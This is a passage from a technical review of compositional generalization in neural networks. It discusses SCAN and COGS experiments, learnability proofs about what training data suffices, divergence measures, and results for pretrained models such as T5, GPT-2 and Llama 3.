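The training sets had up to 90 added verbs, 90 added patterns and 16 added rearranging words, in every combination, and were all about the same size except the smallest. Moisio and colleagues trained 14 networks on each. At all three levels, accuracy on the test item was about 0% to 3% when the training set had few other items of the same type, and rose to between 60% and 90% with many. They found no significant difference between the curve for words and the curves for structures.

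This is good evidence that small Transformers have no special difficulty with structures as such, but it is less direct evidence about COGS. A single word marks each SCAN structure, so a network may learn "opposite" much as it learns a verb, from one introductory example and many similar items. In COGS, the prepositional phrase is thoroughly familiar to the network, but nothing shows that the phrase can go in another position.

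Extra patterns helped with "jump" only when there were few verbs. Similarly, they helped with the rearranging words when few of those were added and hurt when many were. With four added, the rank correlation between the number of patterns and accuracy on the held-out rearranging word was 0.58 (1 would mean that accuracy always rose with the number of patterns). With 16 added, it was −0.65.

Accuracy on "opposite" didn't depend on the other two levels, and it stopped improving at about 60 added patterns. Moisio and colleagues suggest that it stopped improving because the later additions were longer. "Opposite" produces three actions, and the other five suitable three-action patterns were already in the training sets with 30 additions. This again suggests that training items similar to the test item help more than less similar ones.

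### What Condition 1 should count

Condition 1 carries over to phrases if "different arguments" means different kinds of phrase. Different strings evidently aren't enough, because neither the copied words of Jiang and colleagues nor the extra sentences of Moisio and colleagues affected performance on modified subjects. Adding kinds of phrase helps mainly when they also occur in the position where the new phrase appears in training, as Condition 2B requires. COGS seems to need fewer kinds of phrase than SCAN needs verbs. Adding participial phrases, adjectives, relative clauses and plurals was enough to reach about 70%, while the Transformers on "add jump" became reliable only with somewhere between 6 and 60 new verbs.

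The number of kinds also depends on the grammar used to count them. Most grammars would class "a cat", "a big cat" and "a cat on a mat" as noun phrases, but they may differ in how many ways they provide to build one. Moisio and colleagues count the plural as an extra kind because plural forms occur only inside noun phrases, but a linguist might just as well call "cats" the same kind of phrase as "a cat". As long as the count depends on such choices, it is hard to use it to predict accuracy.

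The tests in SLOG, which include relative clauses and questions, show that counting kinds isn't enough in a richer language. Moisio and colleagues trained on a version of SLOG with added participial phrases, adjectives and plurals. Accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 35% on prepositional phrases in subjects, and to about 80% on relative clauses nested three deep, which is shallower than the deepest nesting in training. With the same change in the data, accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

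The format of the output formulas had a large effect on results in some SLOG tests. In questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the formula should have a question mark in the place of the recipient. When the terms followed the word order of the sentence, the networks wrote the question mark more than once in 63.2% of cases. A logically equivalent order reduced this to 18.1%, probably because the term for the jacket then came before the roles to be filled. The same reordering eliminated the little accuracy the networks had on relative clauses in subjects.

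With all the changes to data and format combined, average accuracy on the SLOG tests that Moisio and colleagues used rose from 27.7% to 47.7%. They attribute most of the gain to the added kinds of noun phrase. They used only Transformers, with one set of training settings per experiment, and other networks may respond differently. For example, in Wu and colleagues' experiments with participial phrases, the LSTM gained about twice as much as the Transformer when those phrases had their own symbol.

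## What can be proved about sufficient training data

Jiang and colleagues do not quantify "sufficient", and later experiments have given different numbers for different networks, training times and output formats. A proof can give an exact number because it specifies what the learner assumes. How much we can infer from that number about a Transformer depends on how closely the Transformer matches those assumptions.

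### When one shared context is enough

*Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages* (Clark and Eyraud, 2007) describes languages in which one shared context is enough to prove that two strings are equivalent. A string's context is everything to its left and right in a sentence, so the context of "jump" in "look and jump twice" is "look and _ twice".

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s to group words by their contexts. Clark and Eyraud point out that this could mean grouping strings that share all their contexts or strings that share only some. A learner can swap two strings freely only if they share all their contexts, but a finite set of sentences can only show that they share some. Clark and Eyraud call a language substitutable if any two strings that share one context share all of them, so a learner that sees one shared context can swap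 the strings freely.

Their algorithm for learning these languages is short:

1. List every string of words inside the training sentences, and link two strings if they occur in the same context.
2. Follow the links in chains. If *u* is linked to *v* and *v* to *w*, put all three in one class.
3. Write a grammar with one category per class, and one rule for each way of cutting a string in two.

Clark and Eyraud proved that this works for every substitutable language with a context-free grammar, in which each rule expands one category regardless of its surroundings. After finitely many sentences, the algorithm has a correct grammar and keeps it, and it never accepts a sentence outside the language. It needs at most one well-chosen example per rule of the true grammar. For the language *c*, *acb*, *aacbb* and so on, the first two strings are enough. Both are complete sentences, so *acb* can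 replace the *c* inside *acb* to give *aacbb*, and repeating this step gives all the others.

The algorithm also handles phrases as arguments. Clark and Eyraud gave it six short sentences, including "the man died", "the man who is hungry died" and "is the man hungry ?". From the first two, it infers that "the man" and "the man who is hungry" are equivalent, and from another pair it infers the same for "hungry" and "ordering dinner". It therefore accepts "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner ?", although no training question contains a relative clause, and rejects "is the man who hungry is ordering dinner ?". By the same reasoning, it would put a prepositional phrase into a COGS subject after seeing one in an object.

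But English isn't substitutable, and Clark and Eyraud concede that the learned grammars accept far too many strings. In the same six sentences, "is hungry" and "who is hungry died" both fit "the man _ .", so the algorithm also accepts "the man who who is hungry died died".

### SCAN needs two contexts

Lake and Baroni's grammar for SCAN isn't substitutable either. "Jump" and "turn left" can both stand alone as commands, but only "jump" can be followed by "left". After training on the "add jump" set, Clark and Eyraud's algorithm would correctly accept "jump twice", but it would also wrongly accept "turn left left". It would even accept "walk" followed by any number of "twice"s, because "walk" and "walk twice" can both stand alone.

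No other single context would do better. Every SCAN context that takes "jump" also takes either "turn" (before a direction) or "turn left" (everywhere else). But two contexts together can pick out the verbs:

| Context | Strings that fit |
|---|---|
| _ | every command |
| _ left | the four verbs, "turn", and longer strings such as "walk and jump" |
| look and _ | the four verbs, "turn left", "jump twice" and every other phrase without a conjunction |
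| both "_ left" and "look and _" | only the four verbs |

A learner that already knew which strings fit each context could therefore use "jump left" and "look and jump" to identify "jump" as a verb. This is Condition 2A with the number set to two. The original training set provides only the first row.

Yoshinaka's *Identification in the Limit of k, l-Substitutable Context-Free Languages* follows up Clark and Eyraud's result with a family of language classes indexed by two numbers, *k* and *l*. All these results concern only which strings belong to a language, so a learner that accepts "jump twice" still has to work out that it means JUMP JUMP.

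### Counting shared functions

A simple made-up example brings in outputs. It illustrates the counting and isn't a model of any network. Suppose that each function and each argument has a hidden list of *d* numbers, and that the output is the sum of their products, position by position. The learner sees only outputs and knows that *d* is 2. Training shows a new argument N with two functions:

| Function | Known argument A | Known argument B | New argument N |
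|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| F3 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| F4 | 2 | 1 | ? |

Each list has only two numbers, so the column for N must be a weighted sum of the columns for A and B. F1 shows that the weight on A is 2, and F2 shows that the weight on B is 3. F3 must therefore give 2 + 3 = 5, and F4 must give 4 + 3 = 7.

If N had appeared only with F1, the amount of B would be unknown and F3 could give any number. A second shared function with the row (2, 0, 4), double that of F1, wouldn't help, because it carries the same information. In general the learner needs *d* independent shared functions. It also needs to have seen F3 with *d* independent known arguments, so in this example Conditions 1 and 2A have the same threshold.

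If we drop the hidden lists and let the learner store any output for any function-argument pair, no amount of data on other pairs determines the output for a pair missing from training. For example, F3 applied to N could be anything, even if training showed N with a thousand other functions.

Condition 2B also fits here. If a thousand known columns were all multiples of one another, that would be good evidence that *d* is 1, in which case one shared function would be enough.

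### Proofs for models with parts

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a similar result for models with continuous inputs. Their running example is a program that draws two simple shapes, called sprites, in one image. One component function draws each sprite from its position, size, shape and colour, and a composition function lays one drawing over the other. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

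- The functions are smooth enough to have derivatives.
- Training has compositional support, meaning that every value of each component in the test also occurs in training, in some combination.
- Training has sufficient support, meaning that the examples containing a given sprite together reveal all of it. If another sprite hides part of it, training must also include images with the front sprite elsewhere, until every pixel has been visible at least once.
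- The model's component functions agree with the true ones at one starting point.

Sufficient support means that the derivatives of the composition function with respect to the sprite, summed over those images, have full rank. This condition plays the same role as the independent functions in the table. When it holds, a model that has the true composition function and fits the training distribution exactly is correct on every new combination.

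Wiedemer and colleagues also tested this on images in which one sprite stayed in a base configuration while the other varied, so each sprite appeared with only one partner. They measured R², the share of variation in the images that a model accounts for. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on combinations like those in training and −0.500 over all combinations, which is worse than always guessing the average image. A model with the compositional structure scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two sets.

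The "add jump" set resembles those images, since "jump" appears in only one context and every function appears with other verbs. SCAN's words are discrete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that one context is enough for a learner that already knows how functions act on arguments, but not for one that has to discover this.

#### Connected support and coverage

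*Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug et al., 2024) and *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt et al., 2025) both use a condition called connected support. It rules out training sets in which some group of modules (reusable parts, such as functions) is never combined with the others. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour et al., 2026) summarises the common requirement of this line of work as training data that shows each module in each position, in sufficiently diverse combinations.

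If each SCAN word is a module, "add jump" lacks connected support, because "jump" never occurs in a command with any other word. But connected support isn't enough for ordinary networks. They failed on "around right", where "right" occurs with every verb, and on the version of "add jump" that had three known verbs and showed "jump" once inside a longer command.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) considers a weaker learner that relies on pattern matching and can generalise reliably only by swapping fragments that give the same result in the same context. This doesn't help on "add jump", because "jump" yields JUMP where "walk" yields WALK. The principle fits the Transformer's success after Patel and colleagues relabelled JUMP as WALK, since the two words then give identical results as bare commands. It doesn't explain the networks that succeeded with 100 verbs and the original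 labels, so they must have done more than swap such fragments.

### Learners that can't chain equivalences

Clark and Eyraud's algorithm relies on inferring that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Some learners can't make this inference however much data they get.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which keep their internal representation fixed and train only the final layer of weights. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they have in common. Under that assumption, Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that the model's output is a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components that occurred in training. For an input with two components whose pairing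 is new, the output is

*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂).

Suppose a task has two classes of items, with A and C in one class and D and F in the other. The model must give a positive output for two items of the same class and a negative output otherwise. Training leaves out the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C), and the model's output for each of these pairs (x, y) is *f*₁(x) + *f*₂(y). The outputs for (A, C) and (D, F) should be positive, so their sum should be positive. The outputs for (A, F) and (D, C) should be negative, so their sum should be negative. But both sums equal *f*₁(A) + *f*₁(D) + *f*₂(C) + *f*₂(F), so the model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong.

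A kernel model can, however, infer the ordering A > C from A > B and B > C, because it can give each item a value and compare the values.

The restriction is also looser for inputs with more components. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context determines which of two features matters. Training includes every pairing of a context with a feature but leaves out some pairs of features. The sum can then include a value for each pair of context and feature. The task requires only these values, so the model can in principle get every new case right.

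The model may still fail, depending on the training data. It may partly memorise its examples even while extracting the right rule, or it may rely on a shortcut that happens to hold in training, such as "commands of more than one word never produce JUMP". Lippl and Stachenfeld found the predicted behaviour in convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on tasks that a sum can solve.

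Unlike kernel models, the networks in the SCAN experiments change their representations in training, as the embedding of "jump" did when Patel and colleagues added verbs. The theory suggests that this change could matter because a model with fixed representations and this kind of similarity can't build up a word class by chaining equivalences between pairs.

### Symbols the model has never seen

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, give a guarantee for tokens that share no context with known ones. The model has to classify strings by template. For example, strings of the form αα get the label +1 and those of the form αβ get −1, where α and β are any two different tokens. The test strings, such as CC, use tokens absent from training.

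The crucial assumption is token symmetry, meaning the model's measure of similarity between two strings stays the same when all the tokens are renamed consistently. For example, AA must be as similar to BC as DD is to EF. Such a model treats every new token as equivalent to the old ones from the start, whereas Conditions 2A and 2B require the training data to establish that equivalence.

What can still go wrong is accidental overlap. If two training strings happen to share a token, the model sees a similarity that has nothing to do with their templates. Guan and Bradic prove that a trained model's score for a new string stays within a computable distance of the score from an ideal model that knows only templates. The bound fails with probability at most

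*r* e^(−*np*/8) + δ,

where *r* is the number of templates, *n* the number of training examples, *p* the frequency of the rarest template and δ a margin of error that one chooses. If the ideal model's answer is clear enough to survive that distance, the trained model's answer is right.

A larger vocabulary makes overlap rarer. If each string uses two different tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of *m*, two strings share at least one with probability (4*m* − 6)/(*m*(*m* − 1)). This is 38% for 10 tokens, 4% for 100 and 0.4% for 1,000. In this proof, then, adding words helps without adding examples, as it did for small Transformers on SCAN. The bound also depends on which strings overlap, which can differ between two training sets with the same token frequencies.

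The result doesn't apply to "jump twice", because the model it describes only chooses among fixed labels and never has to output a new symbol. It also covers only models that train their last layer on top of fixed features.

### What the COGS training set supports

In all of these proofs, whether the training data is sufficient depends on what the learner treats as equivalent. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* measures this dependence on COGS. Its coverage scores were mentioned earlier for single words, and the table gives them for the whole test set. Each row includes the merges in the rows above it.

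| What the analysis treats as the same | Test sentences covered (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.6 |
| Different depths of repeated nesting | 25.6 |
| Positions with the same final role, wherever they are embedded | 34.4 |
| Agents, themes and recipients | 69.2 |
| Words of the same class | 95.9 |

Nearly all of the first 25.6% comes from the six types in which a known verb changes its sentence pattern, for example from active to passive. The verb is at the root of the structure in both patterns, so it needs no merging.

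Coverage of sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject starts at 2.5%. It rises to 60.4% when positions with the same final role are counted as one, and to 92.0% when agents, themes and recipients are counted as one. Kim and Linzen's Transformer scored zero on these sentences. Coverage and the Transformer's score measure different things, but together they suggest that the training data would support the right answer for a learner that treated subjects and objects alike, and that the Transformer didn't learn to treat them alike.

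The main gap is deeply nested prepositional phrases, where coverage is 22% even after all the merges in the table. Treating "in", "on" and "beside" as the same relation, along with other broad merges, raises this to 98.5%. But these merges also reduce all the sentence templates in COGS to two, and a learner with two templates would accept many sentences that aren't English. This is the same problem as "turn left left", and coverage can't detect it because the score doesn't include the wrong sentences that a merge allows.

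The merges are chosen in advance, and the positions come from the logical forms rather than the sentences. The analysis therefore measures what would follow from an equivalence but does not explain how a learner might find it.

### Distance between training and test

Another way to judge a training set is to measure how much it differs from the test set. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers and colleagues proposed two scores that run from 0 to 1. Atom divergence measures how far the frequencies of the basic elements differ between the two sets, and compound divergence does the same for combinations of elements. They looked for splits with low atom divergence and high compound divergence, so that the test set combines familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. On CFQ, their dataset of questions paired with database queries, accuracy fell sharply as compound divergence rose.

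Moisio and colleagues found the opposite in their SCAN experiments. Across 24 training sets with different numbers of verbs, the correlation between compound divergence and accuracy on "jump" was 0.94, where 1 means they rise together in a straight line. The correlation was 0.96 for new patterns and 0.89 for new rearranging words.

The sign flips because the two groups raised divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues moved the test combinations further from those in training, which makes the test harder. Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and added new kinds of items to the training set. Suppose training and test both use the same four verbs equally often, so their verb frequencies match exactly. If 96 more verbs are added to training, and all 100 are equally frequent, each has a share of 1% there, while the four in the test still have 25% each. The two distributions now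 overlap by only 4%, but the training set provides much better evidence for the rule.

Atom divergence also rose in Moisio and colleagues' training sets, while Keysers and colleagues wanted it low, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do conflict with the broader claim that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of generalising. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the notion is too vague to be a general measure. It might still be useful for comparing splits of one dataset with a fixed vocabulary.

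### Functions applied in sequence

Pruthi and colleagues also use a distance measure but combine it with a second property of the data. Their tasks apply several functions in a row to a string of six letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or shifting each letter one place along the alphabet. The model reads the names of the functions and the string, and the test uses function sequences that are absent from training. "Direct" models learn to write only the final string, while "step-by-step" models also write the string after each function.

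The distance measure is module coverage, which compares how often each function appears in each position, and next to each other function, in training and test. For a single position it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ *p*_test ln(*p*_test / *p*_train),

added up over the functions. If two functions each come first half the time in the test, but 90% and 10% of the time in training, D is about 0.51. If one of them never comes first in training, D is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the average divergence across positions grew.

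By a measure of this kind, "add jump" is infinitely hard because "jump twice" never appears in training. It remains infinitely hard when training includes 100 known verbs, even though Transformers then succeed. Module coverage, like compound divergence, does not count evidence from other items of the same kind.

The second property is composition equivalence. Two sequences of functions are equivalent if they compute the same overall function. For many strings, for example, sorting and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then sorting. If the training data includes a sequence equivalent to the test sequence, a direct model can answer without composing anything new.

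To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues ran pairs of sequences on 1,000 strings, linked the pairs whose outputs agreed often enough, and grouped linked sequences into classes. They then trained direct models on splits where the training and test sets shared either no classes or all of them.

| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy, no shared classes (%) | Accuracy, all classes shared (%) |
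|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4 | 70 |
| 25% | 8 | 73 |
| 50% | 28 | 84 |
| 75% | 68 | 88 |
| 95% | 84 | 91 |

With the loosest threshold, which catches even weak equivalences, direct models almost never got a sequence right unless its class had appeared in training. With stricter thresholds, the training and test sets still contained many near-equivalents, which greatly inflated accuracy. Even when a sequence's class had appeared in training, the models sometimes got the sequence wrong, especially if the class had only a few members.

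Pruthi and colleagues also built a dataset in which no two sequences of functions were equivalent, using six random functions that replace each letter with another. Direct models scored zero on unseen sequences of every length from two to six functions. Adding a function that does nothing raised accuracy to nearly perfect, because "replace, do nothing" and "do nothing, replace" are the same function, so unseen sequences had equivalents in the training data.

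The zero score is hard to reconcile with reading Jiang and colleagues' conditions as sufficient. With two functions in a row there are 36 possible sequences, and about 29 of them were in training. On average, each function came second after nearly five different first functions, and the first functions had most of their second functions in common. If the first functions are counted as arguments, Conditions 1 and 2A hold about as well as they can with six functions. Yet the step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same sequences. The difference was in the training outputs, because the step-by-step models had to write down the first function's result before applying the second function to it.

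## Language models pretrained on large corpora

Nearly all the networks so far learned only from SCAN, COGS or another small artificial language. A pretrained language model first trains on a large body of ordinary text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words, before researchers apply it to the test task. They either fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task's own examples, or leave its weights unchanged and put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text the model continues.

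Pretrained language models do far better on "add jump" than networks trained from scratch. English text contains "jump" in many of the places where it contains "walk" and "run", so these models may already meet Jiang and colleagues' Condition 2A before they are given any SCAN commands, which could explain the difference.

### T5 on SCAN

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned T5, a Transformer that Google had pretrained to fill gaps in English web text. They used versions with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and also trained the smallest version from random weights. The last column of the table gives accuracy on SCAN's length split, where the test outputs are longer than any in training.

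| Model | Add jump (%) | Around right (%) | Opposite right (%) | Length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, not pretrained | 1.4 | 5.3 | 30.5 | 19.4 |
| T5-small | 84.1 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 10.9 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 33.2 | 99.2 | 14.4 |
| T5-3B | 99.0 | 27.4 | 90.0 | 3.3 |
| T5-11B | 98.3 | 49.2 | 99.1 | 2.0 |

(The figures for 3B and 11B come from single runs.)

Furrer and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words for one another, by giving them similar representations. If so, the pretrained weights would in effect supply the evidence for Condition 2A that the SCAN training set lacks.

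"Around right" seems to fit, since that split already meets Condition 2A but not Condition 1. English can't easily supply the missing second direction in "walk around X", because outside SCAN "around" doesn't mean four turns with a step after each. The same paper lists a score of 53.3% on this split for an ordinary Transformer trained from scratch, slightly above the largest T5's score.

But "opposite right" has the same counts, and T5-11B still scored 99.1%. So the conditions, even with help from English, can't explain why one split is nearly solved and the other isn't. The longer outputs of "around" may partly explain the difference, since T5 did very badly on the length split.

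### Pretraining without English

Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested the substitution hypothesis by changing the pretraining data. If pretraining helps because the model learns that "jump" is like "walk", a model pretrained on little or no English shouldn't benefit.

| Pretraining data | Add jump (%) | Around right (%) | COGS (%) |
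|---|---|---|---|
| None (T5-base architecture) | 0.0 | 18.1 | 32.3 |
| Mostly English web text (T5-base) | 93.6 | 38.4 | 83.3 |
| 101 languages, under 5% English (mT5-base) | 9.7 | 16.7 | 83.4 |
| Mostly program code (CodeT5-base) | 5.2 | 62.1 | 82.6 |
| Protein sequences (same size) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 16.1 |
| German–French translation (a smaller model) | 62.7 | 45.0 | 83.4 |

Orhan concludes that the results cast doubt on the hypothesis, because pretraining on multilingual text, on code and on translation all helped. This holds for COGS and for the average over all SCAN splits. On "add jump" alone, however, the three language models of the same size scored roughly as the hypothesis predicts. The model trained mostly on English scored 93.6%, and the other two scored below 10%.

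The German–French model is hard to explain because it had no English pretraining and still scored 62.7%, against 2.9% for the same architecture trained from scratch. Translation may teach a model to carry over each word separately, which is close to what SCAN requires, but this is a guess. Size also matters, since a multilingual model of about three billion parameters reached 40.0% on "add jump" and 90.0% on "around right". In the same experiments, T5-3B, which was pretrained mostly on English, scored only 37.0% on "around right". Nothing in the conditions predicts that the multilingual model would score higher.

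### Words and phrases in COGS

Except for the protein model, every pretrained model that Orhan tested on COGS scored between 82.6% and 84.6%, suspiciously close to the 85.7% that a model would get by solving every lexical generalization type and no structural one.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, repeated the T5-base run and reported the lexical score separately. T5 scored 96.3% on the lexical types and 83.3% overall, which implies about 5% on the three structural types. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites other work in which models scored near 90% on lexical cases and near 0% on structural ones. Formulas without variables raised the structural score only to 10%.

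Web text is full of subjects like "the cake on the table", yet the four pretrained models in Wu and colleagues' tally all scored 0% on such subjects in COGS after fine-tuning. Seeing these subjects in English was not enough for those models, which is a problem for the idea that pretraining meets the conditions for applying a function to a new argument in advance. The function in COGS maps a subject to its place in a formula, and English text doesn't contain those formulas. However, Jabbar and colleagues found in 2025 that pretrained language models handle these subjects easily. The disagreement may come from the models or from the output format, which makes a large difference for networks trained from scratch.

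### Solving SCAN with a prompt

Language models solved SCAN's length split in 2022 without any fine-tuning. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, and two prompts:

1. The first prompt contains 8 examples of splitting a command into smaller ones. "Look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk".
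2. The second contains 14 examples of translating commands into actions. The model translates the smallest command first, and each answer goes into the prompt before the next question.

Accuracy was 99.7% with splitting and 16.2% with the same 14 translation examples but no splitting, so the model's difficulty was assembling a long answer in one go. All 13 errors with splitting involved function words. In six, the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in seven it treated "after" as "and".

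The method did equally well on the other SCAN splits, but that result doesn't show how it would do on "add jump" as Lake and Baroni meant it. The 14 examples, chosen to cover the whole meaning of the language, include "jump left", which is the kind of example the original test withholds. The prompt also lets the model write "LOOK" * 2 for "look twice", and a script expands the result. A model trained on code has seen that notation applied to a great many different strings.

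Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, extended the method to COGS with more elaborate prompts and scored 99.2%, this time including the structural types. A series of prompts shows the model how to find the clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases of a sentence, and the model then translates a sequence of simpler sentences. The researchers chose a pool of 89 training examples, with one for each verb in two classes (verbs whose subject acts and verbs whose subject is affected) and three for each type of verb phrase. For every test sentence, a matching procedure added one to three of these to a fixed set of 28. The outputs had no variables.

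A prompt that marks noun phrases as units gives the model the information that "the cake" and "the cake on the table" are the same kind of phrase, which small Transformers fail to learn from COGS. The result is therefore good evidence that a language model can use this equivalence when the prompt supplies it, but weaker evidence that the model would infer it from the training examples.

#### Commands that spell out their own solution

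Splitting a command works on SCAN because the command already names every function and the order in which to apply them. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) count this as one of the simplifications that make SCAN and COGS easier than composition in general. In their task, TranSGrid, a model is given two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must produce a sequence of operations, such as shifting a row or rotating a small block, that turns the first board into the second. Operations can overlap and undo one another.

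Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers from scratch on 30 million examples, so their results are not direct evidence about pretrained models. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out problems, 55.3% of a set designed to make the operations interfere with one another, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that set. When they supplied every operation but the last, the score rose back to about its level on ordinary problems. Jiang and colleagues' conditions cover only the easier situation, where the input specifies which function to apply.

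### New words for a pretrained model

COGS shows "hedgehog" only once in training, as a subject. That restriction has little effect on T5, because its pretraining text surely contains "hedgehog" as an object too. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier results therefore overestimated how well pretrained models generalize compositionally. To test this, they replaced the restricted words with nonsense strings such as "bahufowu", after searching T5's pretraining corpus to check that these strings were absent. In a second test, they used new vocabulary tokens whose vectors had not been updated in pretraining.

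The table gives T5-base's accuracy after fine-tuning. "Same role" means new sentences that use the word in the role it had in training, and "new role" covers the lexical generalization types in COGS.

| Restricted words | Same role (%) | New role (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Nonsense strings (range over four kinds) | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New tokens, random vectors | 79.3 | 36.8 |
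| New tokens, average of the existing vectors plus noise | 37.9 | 7.0 |
| New tokens, vectors left unused in pretraining | 40.4 | 6.8 |

T5 did no worse with nonsense strings in new roles than in familiar ones. In new roles, it scored about 16 to 22 points lower with these strings than with ordinary words, but the loss seems to come from handling the strings at all, not from composing. This is fairly encouraging, since T5 had never seen "bahufowu" and still moved it from subject to object about as well as it used it as a subject.

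T5 used new tokens with random vectors correctly 79% of the time in a familiar role and 37% of the time in a new role. About 97% of its outputs for the lexical types contained at least one of these tokens, so it could write them, but it made errors in the rest of the formula.

Averaged and unused vectors did even worse. This might be the same problem that Lazić and colleagues saw with Gemma's unused tokens, whose vectors are nearly identical. Kim and colleagues also warn that their version of T5's software handled spaces around added tokens oddly.

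#### More pretraining, worse results

To find the cause of the problem, Kim and colleagues varied how much pretraining T5-small received, giving the new tokens random vectors in every case.

| Tokens of pretraining text | Same role (%) | New role (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| 1 million | 83.4 | 79.1 |
| 50 million | 68.6 | 60.2 |
| 100 million | 94.2 | 91.8 |
| 1 billion | 88.3 | 84.2 |
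| 1 trillion | 80.2 | 32.6 |

They describe this as inverse scaling, meaning that more training data gives worse results. The trend isn't steady, since accuracy recovers sharply at 100 million tokens. The model in the last row was also trained on text from the web instead of Wikipedia. Still, the model trained on a trillion tokens is the only one with a wide gap between the two columns, and it did far worse in new roles than the model with no pretraining.

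All six models were fine-tuned on the same COGS examples, so the new words had equal support by any count of arguments and shared functions, yet the scores ran from 33% to 92%. For pretrained models, then, success can't depend on the fine-tuning set alone. One plausible reason is that heavy pretraining fixes how a network represents nouns, and the changes from fine-tuning are too small to make a new word's random vector fit that representation. In Patel and colleagues' SCAN experiment, a network with a frozen encoder and decoder did learn to handle "jump", but ordinary training steps could move the new vectors freely.

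### Removing a construction from the corpus

Editing the corpus and training a language model on the result gives cleaner control over what the model has seen. Misra and Mahowald did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) for the English pattern of article, adjective, numeral and noun, as in "a beautiful five days". The pattern is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun.

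Models trained on a modest amount of text learned the pattern, with help from related constructions, even when the corpus contained no genuine instance of it. Taken literally, Condition 1 is not met, because the function never appears with any argument in training. Evidence from similar functions also seems to count, as in Loula and colleagues' "jump around right" experiment.

### Classes before individual verbs

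How easily a language model can assign a new verb to a class may depend on what the model learns first. If it stores facts about each verb and groups the verbs later, it has to accumulate facts about the new verb before it can classify it. If it learns broad classes early, a few examples might be enough to pick the class.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked at this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using 450 saved copies from 400,000 training steps. They compared verbs that take different kinds of noun after the same preposition. After "gave … to the", likely words are recipients such as "family" or "public", and after "went … to the" they are places such as "airport". For each verb they averaged the model's predictions over many real sentences, then measured the distance between two verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

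D(*A*, *B*) = ½ KL(*A* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*B* ‖ *M*), with *M* = (*A* + *B*)/2,

where *A* and *B* are the two sets of probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is 0 when the predictions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no word in common.

The class of "give" and the class of "go" separated about 50 steps before verbs within either class began to differ from each other. For verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", differences between the classes and within them appeared at the same time. Individual verbs never separated before their classes did. Differences within a class then kept growing until the end of training.

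Jian and Manning also built a comparison model that learns only by storing examples, counting the words that follow each verb in the corpus. With little data, verbs of the same class became less similar because each happened to be followed by different words. They became more similar only as the counts grew. GPT-2 did not show this early divergence.

Wang and colleagues found the same order, broad categories first, in their tiny Transformers. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary English with a realistic vocabulary, which makes the pattern more relevant to large models. But the GPT-2 experiment follows verbs that were in the corpus from the start, so it doesn't test a verb introduced late, like "jump" in SCAN. It also covers only verbs, in one language and one architecture.

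Some evidence also suggests that a function doesn't spread to every class of verbs at once. GPT-2 learned relative clauses such as "the person that Optimus spoke with" at a median of step 950 for verbs like "speak", but only at step 1,900 for verbs like "give". Jian and Manning note that the frequency of each construction could explain the order in which abstractions appear.

### Llama 3 and programs that do the same thing

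Pruthi and colleagues studied a larger pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on a task from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench in which the model reads a program and predicts its output. The data contain several differently written programs for the same function, so the task can be used to test the effect of composition equivalence.

They fine-tuned the model on the same number of examples from splits in which none, half or all of the tested functions also appeared in training under another implementation. Accuracy rose substantially as more functions were shared. Fine-tuning brought only a minimal gain on functions with no other implementation in training. The pattern held when random strings replaced the function names, so the model wasn't just looking up answers by name. Accuracy improved on a few functions without a shared implementation, such as minLength, perhaps because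 similar functions existed under other names.

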